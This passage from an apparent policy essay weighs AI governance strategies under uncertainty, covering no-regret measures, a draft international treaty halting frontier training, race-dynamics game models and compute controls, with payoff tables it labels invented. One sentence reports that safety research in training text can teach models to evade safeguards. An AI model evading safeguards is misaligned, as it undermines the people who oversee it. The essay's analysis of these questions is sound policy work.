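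A more varied panel would probably have disagreed more, since seven colleagues at one think tank are likely to share assumptions about which measures are worth discussing. A method like the "Policy Delphi" might have revealed those assumptions. It explores the conflicts between experts' views, whereas an ordinary Delphi study guides experts towards consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a Policy Delphi held with 29 European AI experts over two rounds in 2024.

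### Spending without limit, regulating lightly

Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar list of recommendations in *Radical Optionality*, but they base it on argument instead of scoring. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while becoming much better able to regulate it later.

Their case rests on four assumptions. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a transition at least comparable to the industrial revolution. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. This last assumption is why they cannot wait until the systems exist. If an agency could hire the right experts in a month, it could safely start later.

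Most of the measures would give governments information or staff. Developers would publish their safety policies and report the more sensitive details to a public agency, and auditors would later check the policies and whether companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if no law had been broken. Governments would test models, share findings with allies, write voluntary standards for protecting models from theft, and recruit more technical talent than today's rules require.

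Winter and Bullock also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models the rules cover. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to cover such models.

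They expect these measures to place a negligible burden on companies. They say an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

The "radical" part is how much Winter and Bullock would have governments commit to keeping options open: "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even if there were a 95 per cent chance that the money was wasted, the remaining 5 per cent would justify the cost a thousand times over.

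Taken literally, that implies enormous stakes. A $10 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of success would repay its cost a thousand times over on average only if success were worth $200 trillion. But the same stakes could justify a restriction, since a cap with the same chance of the same success would break even at a cost to the economy of $10 trillion. The size of the stakes therefore cannot explain why governments should spend freely but restrict so little.

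Winter and Bullock have other reasons for that. They expect research to continue in authoritarian states, so restraint in democracies might not reduce the overall danger. They think powerful AI could prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. They also point out that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and find it hard to change a regulatory system once it is in place. Where evidence is lacking, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long term, and they admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary principle.

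These are serious arguments, but they are claims about AI and governments that do not follow from the four assumptions. Someone could accept all four and still support a cap if they expected other countries to join it. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier development, both on its merits and because they see no realistic chance of one soon. They add that people who want such a treaty should support capacity-building in the meantime, which is good advice if capacity-building does not use up the time available for the treaty.

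Some critics object that regulators with more power will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise regulators, and that most of the proposed measures provide knowledge and staff, which are hard to abuse. Another objection is that flexible rules move decisions from legislatures to agencies. They concede that governments have to strike a balance, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic in a crisis. Others think private bodies could do the regulating. Winter and Bullock respond that even the leading proposals for private regulation need a competent public office to license and supervise those bodies.

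The remaining objection is that governments may use their new capacity to entrench themselves and punish opponents. Because of this, Winter and Bullock leave any large expansion of emergency powers out of their plan. They acknowledge that a government might need such powers to act quickly in a real emergency, but they think US officials abused powers of this kind in the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

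This fear is reasonable, but it leaves a gap in a strategy for keeping options open, because an agency could discover a dangerous system and have no legal power to stop it. Winter and Bullock argue against a broad federal ban on state AI laws because it would be hard to reverse, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The same slowness would delay any new power to stop a dangerous project.

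### Plans that begin with "no regrets"

An exercise's recommendations sometimes depend mostly on the question its organisers ask. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to the US Capitol to discuss AGI. One question they asked was what "no-regrets" actions the government could take. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes these as steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI.

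The resulting list has six policy options. The government would define advanced AI by what it can do and choose signposts to watch for, test models independently, rehearse emergencies in war games, and exchange information with developers. It would also set up a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center and work more closely with allies. A halt could hardly have made this list, because the case for a halt depends on predicting that AI is likely enough to be dangerous.

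Participants discussed one drastic proposal, a state-led "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. They thought it infeasible and possibly counterproductive because AI research is largely open, global and private. This objection is specific to that project and would apply whichever decision rule the government used.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy for the United States avoids drastic moves in either direction, aiming neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. They consider an all-out race dangerous in itself, because each side may believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they recommend making the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

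This could be very expensive, so the strategy is modest only in that it restricts nobody's research. A country that can absorb an attack is a less attractive target for rivals, but that resilience may not help much if a company loses control of its own system.

RAND has also used games to test how officials might respond to an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the games at RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes players giving priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes biological surveillance, early warning and better intelligence,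 with playbooks for using them.

These are plausible lessons from players who had to improvise. But RAND's "Day After AGI" format starts them on the day after, so they will mostly notice what would have helped them respond. A game that began two years earlier, with a decision about whether to allow the system, might produce a different list.

Philanthropic funders are beginning to take the same approach. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney sets out plans for a new policy team at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, and favours measures that increase option value and are good on as many timelines as possible. One example is a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, which would cost about $84 million a year and, Watney writes, have "essentially no downside".

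Watney's main reason for not fixing strict technical limits today is that expert opinion changes quickly. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to include safety research in models' training text, so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now want it left out, because it can also teach models how to evade safeguards. A law that required the earlier practice would now look like a mistake.

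Even so, Watney does not present small steps as the final policy, and calls for drafting ambitious laws now, because a crisis may suddenly make them possible, and for being ready within a couple of years to endorse measures that would seem radical today. The essay's title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 thought banning dangerous technologies would not work and trusted small decisions instead. Watney points out that the following decades brought test-ban treaties and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of these steps were binding international agreements, and governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric nuclear tests.

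### When the no-regret list is not enough

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?*, an issue of the newsletter *Import AI*, that he had until then advocated only no-regret measures, which would be useful whenever powerful AI arrived. These were independent testing of models, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He wrote that they would "almost certainly not" be sufficient if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

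Clark named three stronger actions that people would probably regret if AI took longer to develop. Extreme security at AI companies would make work there unpleasant and slow progress. Compulsory testing by outsiders before a model's release would be expensive and could provoke a backlash. Dramatic public warnings about specific misuses might give criminals ideas, and people might ignore later warnings if the dangers didn't appear.

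Calling these actions "regretful" describes only one of the two cases, since a government that omits them will regret it if AI arrives soon. Let $b$ be the benefit of such an action on short timelines, $c$ its net cost on long ones, and $p$ the probability of short timelines. The action is worthwhile on average if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the benefit, $b$, is four times the cost, $c$, a chance above 20 per cent is enough. Minimax regret recommends the action whenever $b$ is greater than $c$, whatever the probability. Clark did not put numbers on the benefit or the cost, and the cost is hard to estimate because it includes lost trust, which might make later action harder.

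Clark's examples also show that the boundary is unsettled. His no-regret list includes better security but not extreme security, so the label depends on how far a government takes the measure. He considered compulsory outside testing extremely costly, but about a year later Winter and Bullock described the burden of well-designed compulsory audits, a related measure, as fairly minimal. Someone who wants AI to slow down would also regret the investment in chips, which Clark counted as no-regret.

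A weak measure can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can backfire. Suitable standards for both groups can improve safety and performance more than regulating one group or neither, because the rules commit everyone to doing their part. This is a reason not to assume that a light rule must be a low-regret one, but the result comes from a simplified model of safety standards and does not count against hiring experts or planning for emergencies.

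### No full simulation of AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of AI policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It recommends testing rules in simplified models before governments adopt them, mainly to discover unintended consequences and how people would adapt.

The nearest attempt seems to be *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), which uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate scenarios. This method could cover many more combinations of policies and futures than seven people can score. But an AI model's rating of a scenario is weaker evidence than a simulation of causes and effects. The analysts who studied the Colorado River could trace a shortage to low flows and high demand, whereas a language model might rate a policy highly only because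 the people who wrote its training data tend to favor it.

Nobody has simulated a halt or a cap across the same futures as more modest measures, so the published lists cannot show that the modest measures would do better. For the same reason, people who favour a cap cannot claim that robustness analysis supports it.

The modest measures have also been tested less thoroughly than the word "robust" implies. CFG's evaluators judged that the twenty measures would help in Takeoff, but Takeoff could still end in disaster with all twenty in place. An RDM analyst would test the whole package by searching for futures in which it is not enough. The Colorado analysts did this, and could say how likely a severe decline had to be before their portfolios would probably fall short. The equivalent figure for AI would be the probability of danger at which preparation alone becomes a worse choice than a cap.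 Nobody has calculated that figure for a real policy.

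## Testing a binding international halt or cap

Advocates of halting frontier AI development have published their proposals in enough detail to test by hand. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risks from AI, produced a comparison of strategies and a draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

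### Why MIRI prefers a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses that governments might take. Under "Light-Touch", companies carry on much as they do now. Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks, and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt dangerous projects, an arrangement similar to what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under "Off Switch and Halt", governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and eventually do so, perhaps for decades.

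Barnett and Scher call these scenarios, but they are closer to strategies because each depends largely on what governments choose. Barnett and Scher rate each one on four risks. "Lock-in" here means the world gets stuck with a harmful arrangement, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
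| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

*Barnett and Scher's own ratings.*

On these ratings the halt dominates every alternative, since it is never worse on any risk and always better on at least one. But this depends on which columns the table includes. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits and difficulty of implementation as drawbacks of a halt without rating them. If they had added a column for lost benefits, Light-Touch would have rated better than the halt in it, and the halt would no longer dominate every alternative. The ratings are also based on a general description of each strategy, so they apply to a halt that governments have managed to agree on and enforce.

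Their argument for a halt is that nobody knows how to give a very capable AI system safe goals, and that finding out may take decades. A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid war, stay in control of a rapidly improving system and then turn its advantage into lasting security. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have a 33 per cent chance. They do not think Light-Touch can last, because governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armed forces. Sabotage works only while each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects more strongly that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could strike effectively without nuclear weapons.

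Barnett and Scher accept that governments are not ready to halt, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous projects on demand. Building it does not commit anyone to using it, and they think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want it for dealing with terrorism and other threats. It keeps a drastic measure available, so a planner who values flexibility has good reason to favor it. But, as they acknowledge, someone could abuse the machinery for authoritarian ends.

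### What the draft agreement requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides the treaty text. Members would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

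People could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the main limit. Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it, because a fixed limit on computation would otherwise allow models to become more dangerous every year. To make these rules enforceable, members would move large clusters of AI chips into declared sites.

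The limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which came out in 2024. The leading developers would be over it on the first day, so the draft would halt frontier training rather than cap it at a higher level. The invented table assumes a looser cap, which sacrifices little if progress is slow. The cap would still be the minimax-regret choice as long as its payoff under slow progress stayed above 50, but the loss would be larger than in the table.

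An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions.

Verification would rely mainly on national intelligence agencies, supported by inspectors and whistleblowers. Members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. A member could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours and would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the current draft requires the Council to approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to judge compliance from its own intelligence and from the refusal.

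Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that never joined. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

### Five futures

| Future | What a halt gains | What it loses | What governments could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Little, apart from earlier preparation | Some research and products | The limit, but not the lost years |
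| Powerful and safe AI | Time for society to adapt | Medicines, wealth and perhaps protection from other disasters | The limit, but not deaths that AI would have prevented |
| Dangerous AI, and time helps | The chance to make it safe | Years of benefits from more capable AI | The limit, once research succeeds |
| Dangerous AI, and time does not help | Survival for as long as the halt holds | Those benefits, permanently | The limit, but lifting it would bring the disaster |
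| Dangerous AI, and a partner cheats | Some warning from inspectors and chip records | The government's own technical position | Membership, though perhaps too late |

The case for a halt rests mostly on the third future, where the length of the halt matters a great deal. If researchers had a 5 per cent chance each year of learning how to make advanced AI safe, they would have a 23 per cent chance of succeeding during a five-year halt and a 79 per cent chance during a thirty-year one. Scher and colleagues likewise think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for a long one. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require a research field with years of proven success, wide agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and a single project under worldwide monitoring.

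Some AI companies hope to finish the safety research sooner by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They think nobody should be confident in the plan, though they don't claim it must fail. If it succeeds, most of a thirty-year halt would be wasted.

For many years, governments would not be able to tell whether they were in the third future or the fourth. Suppose they start by giving a 50 per cent chance that time helps, at the 5 per cent annual rate. After thirty years without success, they should still give an 18 per cent chance that it does. They would then have to decide whether to keep forgoing the benefits of advanced AI for a solution that probably doesn't exist.

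In the fourth future, lifting the halt is worse than keeping it, so the halt's value depends on how long it holds. With a 3 per cent annual chance of collapse, it would last about 33 years on average. A planner who cares only whether humanity eventually survives would see almost no difference between the options, while one who counts the decades people live through would strongly prefer the halt.

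The draft also assumes that existing models are not themselves the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running these models did not seem obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Once models can do a substantial part of AI research, they say, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training, which would require more invasive monitoring. A halt would therefore become more burdensome the longer governments wait.

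### Adding the cheating future to the table

The fifth future is a version of the dangerous one in which another treaty member secretly keeps training. Wait still scores 5 and Build capacity still scores 30, because neither involves a treaty that others could break. Suppose Cap scores 15. It does better than Wait because inspectors and chip records give some warning, but worse than Build capacity because the government has stopped its own frontier work and trusted the other members to do the same.

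| Option | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Partner cheats | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Build capacity | 89 | 94 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Cap now | 80 | 60 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

*Invented payoffs; higher is better, except for regret.*

Maximin now picks Build capacity, although it picked Cap now before. One added scenario has reversed a robust recommendation, with every other number unchanged.

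Minimax regret still picks Cap now. If the partner cheats, the cap's regret is only 15, because the best alternative would have scored only 30. Even if cheating reduced the cap's payoff to 0, its regret would be 30, still below its regret of 35 when AI is fast and safe. The cap's maximum regret therefore comes from the benefits it forgoes when AI is safe, not from cheating.

A supporter of the cap could reverse the maximin result again by adding a future in which an unrestrained race leads to war between the great powers, with payoffs of 0 for Wait, 10 for Build capacity and 60 for Cap now. The worst payoff of Build capacity then falls to 10, and Cap now ranks first with a worst payoff of 15. War over AI is no less plausible than cheating on a treaty, so an analyst who includes only one of them has largely decided the result in advance.

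Probabilities show how much cheating the case for a cap can tolerate. Let $p$ be the chance that AI is dangerous and $k$ the chance that the partner cheats if it is, with the two mild futures equally likely. Cap now then has the higher expected payoff if

$$p > \frac{21.5}{61.5 - 55k}.$$

If there is no cheating, the chance of danger must be at least 35 per cent to justify the cap, as before. That threshold rises to 45 per cent if the chance of cheating is one in four and 63 per cent if it is one in two. If the chance of cheating is above about 73 per cent, the cap isn't justified even if danger is certain. These figures leave out cheating in a world where AI is safe, in which the government would lose wealth and influence but survive.

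### When rivals have reason to cooperate

Whether a partner would cheat depends on what it expects to gain. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The winner receives $A$ and the other a smaller amount, $B$. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability $x$, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount $c$, which covers dangers such as misuse, conflict and loss of control.

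A country that accelerates while the other shows restraint improves its expected reward by $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ but incurs the cost $c$. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if

$$c > (0.5-x)(A-B).$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3, so that accelerating gains a country 16 before subtracting the cost $c$. If $c$ is 10, two restrained countries get 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would prefer mutual restraint.

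If $c$ is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so neither wants to break a mutual restraint that gives it 60. But mutual acceleration is also stable, at 30 each, because a country that holds back alone gets 14. Restraint is the better choice for each country only if the chance that the other accelerates is below 47 per cent. Inspections could therefore lead both countries to hold back even if they did not change either country's payoffs, by showing each government that the other is holding back.

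Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with probability $p$ that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Suppose each country responds to any acceleration by accelerating for good. Let $g$ stand for $(0.5-x)(A-B)$. Let $C$ be the return per round from mutual restraint, $D$ the return from mutual acceleration and $F$ the return to a country that accelerates alone. Restraint then holds if

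$$c + \frac{p}{1-p}\,(C-D) > (1-p)\,g + p\,(F-D).$$

Suppose $g$ is 16 and $c$ is 10, as in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, and $C$, $D$ and $F$ are 5, 3 and 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right about 6, so restraint holds. If that chance is 70 per cent, the left side is about 11 and the right about 13, so restraint fails. Rivals have more to lose from a breakdown while AGI is still distant, which is a reason to negotiate early. The example assumes that mutual restraint gives higher payoffs than mutual racing before AGI arrives, which is doubtful because faster progress also brings profitable products sooner.

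*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In Root's basic model, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear when Root adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two papers disagree about the effect of repetition, but in both, cooperation becomes more likely when the shared danger is large.

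Neither directly tests the draft agreement. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will build AGI, so the countries they model can slow down but not stop. They also assume that both governments see the same risks, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

### Why a binding treaty can be worth more than a flexible one

A treaty can change these incentives by penalizing acceleration. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 6 by accelerating against a restrained rival and 16 by accelerating against a fast one. An expected penalty above 6 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 16 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty imposed has to be twice as large.

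Each government accepts a restriction on itself in return for the other's restraint. If either could break its promise without penalty, the incentives would not change. Much of the cap's value in the dangerous future therefore comes from its being binding, even though bindingness is also a drawback for a planner.

An exit clause gives up some of that value for flexibility. Suppose an easy exit would raise the payoff of Cap now in the fast and safe future from 60 to 75, because the government could leave once it learned that AI was safe. Suppose it would also raise the chance that the partner leaves or cheats in the dangerous future from 10 to 40 per cent, which would lower the expected payoff in that future from 64.5 to 48. The easy exit gains 15 points in one future and loses 16.5 in the other, so the hard exit is slightly better if the two are equally likely. A government that thinks AI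 is probably safe should prefer the easy exit, if it signs at all.

The draft makes withdrawal very hard. It has no end date, and a member may leave only if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack a former member's facilities if it later worked towards superintelligence.

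Such terms can still fail. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which was also of unlimited duration, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that worried governments could go further and install switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would make leaving much harder, but they would also let a hostile government cripple the other power's economy.

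A treaty that is hard for one member to leave can still be easy for all the members to change together. On paper, the draft is such a treaty, because the Council can amend anything by consensus and must hold a review every three years. If both powers became convinced that AI was safe, they could lift the halt without a long ratification process.

But consensus also allows either power to keep the halt in place. A country that was behind in AI might go on doubting the evidence of safety because the halt protected it from a stronger rival. The rival would then have to stay in the treaty or surrender its chips. In that case the draft works more like the permanent restriction in the earlier two-period model than like the liftable one. A treaty that lapsed unless both sides renewed it would avoid this problem, but either side could end the halt by refusing to renew. Drafters have to decide whether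 they are more worried about a halt that lasts too long or one that ends too soon.

### Lost benefits, rival states and concentrated power

In response to the objection about lost benefits, the draft argues that people would keep today's AI and that narrow systems for fields such as medicine and climate modelling could go on improving. This offsets only part of the loss, because the most valuable discoveries might need the general systems that the treaty forbids. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can't realise the benefits of AI at all until there is enough stability among competing powers, which is a reason not to count all of those benefits as losses caused by restraint.

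A harder version of the objection is that advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Scher and colleagues do not include it among the objections they answer. If these catastrophes carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and safe advanced AI would remove it completely, a thirty-year halt would add about 3 percentage points of risk. The halt would still lower the overall risk of extinction if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10 per cent to 5.

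If the annual chance were 0.5 per cent, the halt would add about 14 points, more than the whole 10 per cent risk from AI. These figures favour the objection, because they are based on AI providing complete protection at once and not helping anyone create a new disease. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would keep up with biological weapons. If they are right, advanced AI could increase the risk of a pandemic. A halt is therefore hard to justify for someone who thinks that other extinction risks are high and AI is likely to remove them, but much easier for someone who thinks AI would make those risks worse.

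Another objection is that research would continue in rival states, leaving the most cautious countries behind. Scher and colleagues agree that partial restraint achieves little. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement with no enforcement elsewhere might buy a couple of years. The draft therefore extends enforcement to countries that never sign. They also think researchers are few enough to monitor, with about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and perhaps only hundreds who are critical to frontier work.

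This answers the objection as long as cheating requires large data centres and well-known experts. The answer is weaker if a small team can make progress on ordinary hardware, a possibility the draft acknowledges. The threat of force is also much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons. If the members carried out the threat, the treaty could cause the kind of war it is partly meant to prevent, so a full test would also need a scenario for that war.

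A treaty that tracks chips and monitors scientists also gives governments new power over their citizens. According to the draft, the current course is far more dangerous because one to ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. That fear is reasonable, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as "mid" for both the halt and Light-Touch, so concern about concentrated power does not clearly favor either side. Narrow legal powers and public reporting, which Scher and colleagues recommend, would help prevent governments from abusing these powers at home, but two governments would still control the Council.

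### Is infeasibility a scenario or a limit on the options?

The most common objection is that governments will never agree. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and offer a version that starts with smaller measures, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares it to a defensive military alliance and cites past enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. Unlike those enemies, however, governments do not yet agree that the threat from superintelligence is real.

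An analyst can handle this objection by removing the treaty from the options or by adding a scenario in which the other side refuses. Removing the treaty makes preparation look almost free of regret, as the original three-scenario table showed.

Whether to treat a halt as an option or as an uncertain event depends on who is choosing. A small country with no influence over Washington or Beijing cannot choose a worldwide halt, so for that country a halt is an uncertain event. CFG treated a possible pause this way in its advice to Europe. Neither the United States nor China can choose a treaty alone, but each can offer one, and the offer is an option even if acceptance is uncertain.

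Suppose a government builds capacity and also offers a cap that takes effect only if the other side joins. If the other side accepts, the payoffs are the same as for Cap now. If it refuses, the payoffs are the same as for Build capacity, minus 2 points for the diplomatic effort. The largest regret of the offer is 35, which occurs if the other side accepts and AI is fast and safe. The largest regret of building capacity without making an offer is 40, so the offer is the better choice under minimax regret. With a 50 per cent chance of danger, the offer also has the higher expected payoff if the chance of acceptance is above 18 per cent.

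A likely refusal is therefore a weak argument against making a conditional offer, because a refusal does little harm. It is a much better argument against stopping alone, or against plans that neglect everything else while waiting for a treaty. The 2-point loss from a failed offer is also an assumption, and the loss could be larger if the offer used up political support for smaller measures or convinced a rival that the government was weak.

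Infeasibility does sometimes belong among the limits. If a treaty needed a monitoring device that nobody could build in time, no offer would make it available. Political opposition is different because it can change and depends partly on whether anyone makes a serious proposal.

### Where the United States and China stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a halt. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, so the name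 does not mean the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

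None of these announcements limits the size of a training run or lets an inspector into a data centre. MIRI lists a hotline among the steps that could prepare the way for a treaty, but governments that only wanted to manage their rivalry would set one up too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) recommends managing the rivalry, and warns policymakers against choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

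In Abraham and colleagues' model, the talks would make restraint more likely if they convinced both governments that the shared danger was large, or gave each a way to check on the other. The agreement on military decisions has so far done little of either. The new chip restrictions suggest that Washington still cares a great deal about staying ahead, and the more a government values being first, the larger the danger has to be before restraint is in its interest.

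## Testing compute controls

MIRI's proposed halt relies on controlling computing power because governments can count chips and find data centres, while research ideas leave little physical trace. Governments can also control computing power in milder ways. People who argue about "compute controls" often have different measures in mind, and the phrase covers at least four.

A chip registry records where AI chips are and who owns them, and inspectors or devices on the chips can check the record. An export control stops companies from selling certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. A reporting threshold requires developers to disclose information about any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A hard limit forbids training runs above a set size.

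| Measure | Cost if AI turns out to be safe | Can governments undo the rule? | What remains after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Very low | Easily | Almost nothing |
| Registry and verification | Low | Easily | Knowledge of where the chips are |
| Export control | Moderate | Easily | A rival's new chip industry |
| Hard limit | High | Yes, but a treaty partner may have to agree | The lost years |

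*Rough ratings, from the cheapest measure to the most expensive.*

The table's order would change if it ranked the measures by how long their effects last. An export control burdens the country that imposes it much less than a hard limit would, but its effects on the world may last longer.

### Registries and the option of a later limit

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a registry as a database of the location and owner of every AI chip above some performance threshold. The United States could start one without anyone else's cooperation. Large data centres run hot, so intelligence agencies could probably find much of the world's supply of these chips, and existing law probably lets the government demand the information from American companies.

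A registry shows where chips are, but not what they are doing. Marsh therefore also wants a tested way to make a data centre "inference-only", able to run approved models but not to train new ones. If the only sure way to stop training were to unplug the chips, doing so would cut off AI companies' main source of revenue, and they would lobby hard against any agreement. The plan includes public money to develop the equipment, trials in small data centres, and an agency with a few thousand installers and auditors. This would make a later limit easier to enforce and less costly for AI companies, although approved models could still do AI research.

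Neither measure stops anyone from training a model today. Their value lies in the later choice they make possible, and the earlier two-period model gives a rough idea of how large that value is. There, being able to act on a warning was worth $80pw$, with $p$ the chance that AI is dangerous and $w$ the chance of a timely warning, but that assumed the government could enforce the restriction. If it can do so only with probability $v$, the option is worth

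$$80\,p\,w\,v.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.3, $w$ is 0.5, and a registry raises $v$ from 0.3 to 0.8. The registry then saves 6 points on average, compared with the 20 points lost to a restriction that stays in force. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent, the registry saves only 1 point, so even a sceptic should support a registry whose burden is less than 1 point.

Delay also weakens this option. Marsh points out that an agreement will become harder to verify as the number of chips in the world grows and China makes more of its own.

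CFG, whose evaluators judged twenty measures against five scenarios, includes verification technology among its recommendations for Europe. Its published assessment varies a good deal between the scenarios:

| Scenario | CFG's rating of verification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Race | Essential | Rivals can check each other's commitments |
| Diplomacy | Essential | A pause or a safety standard becomes credible |
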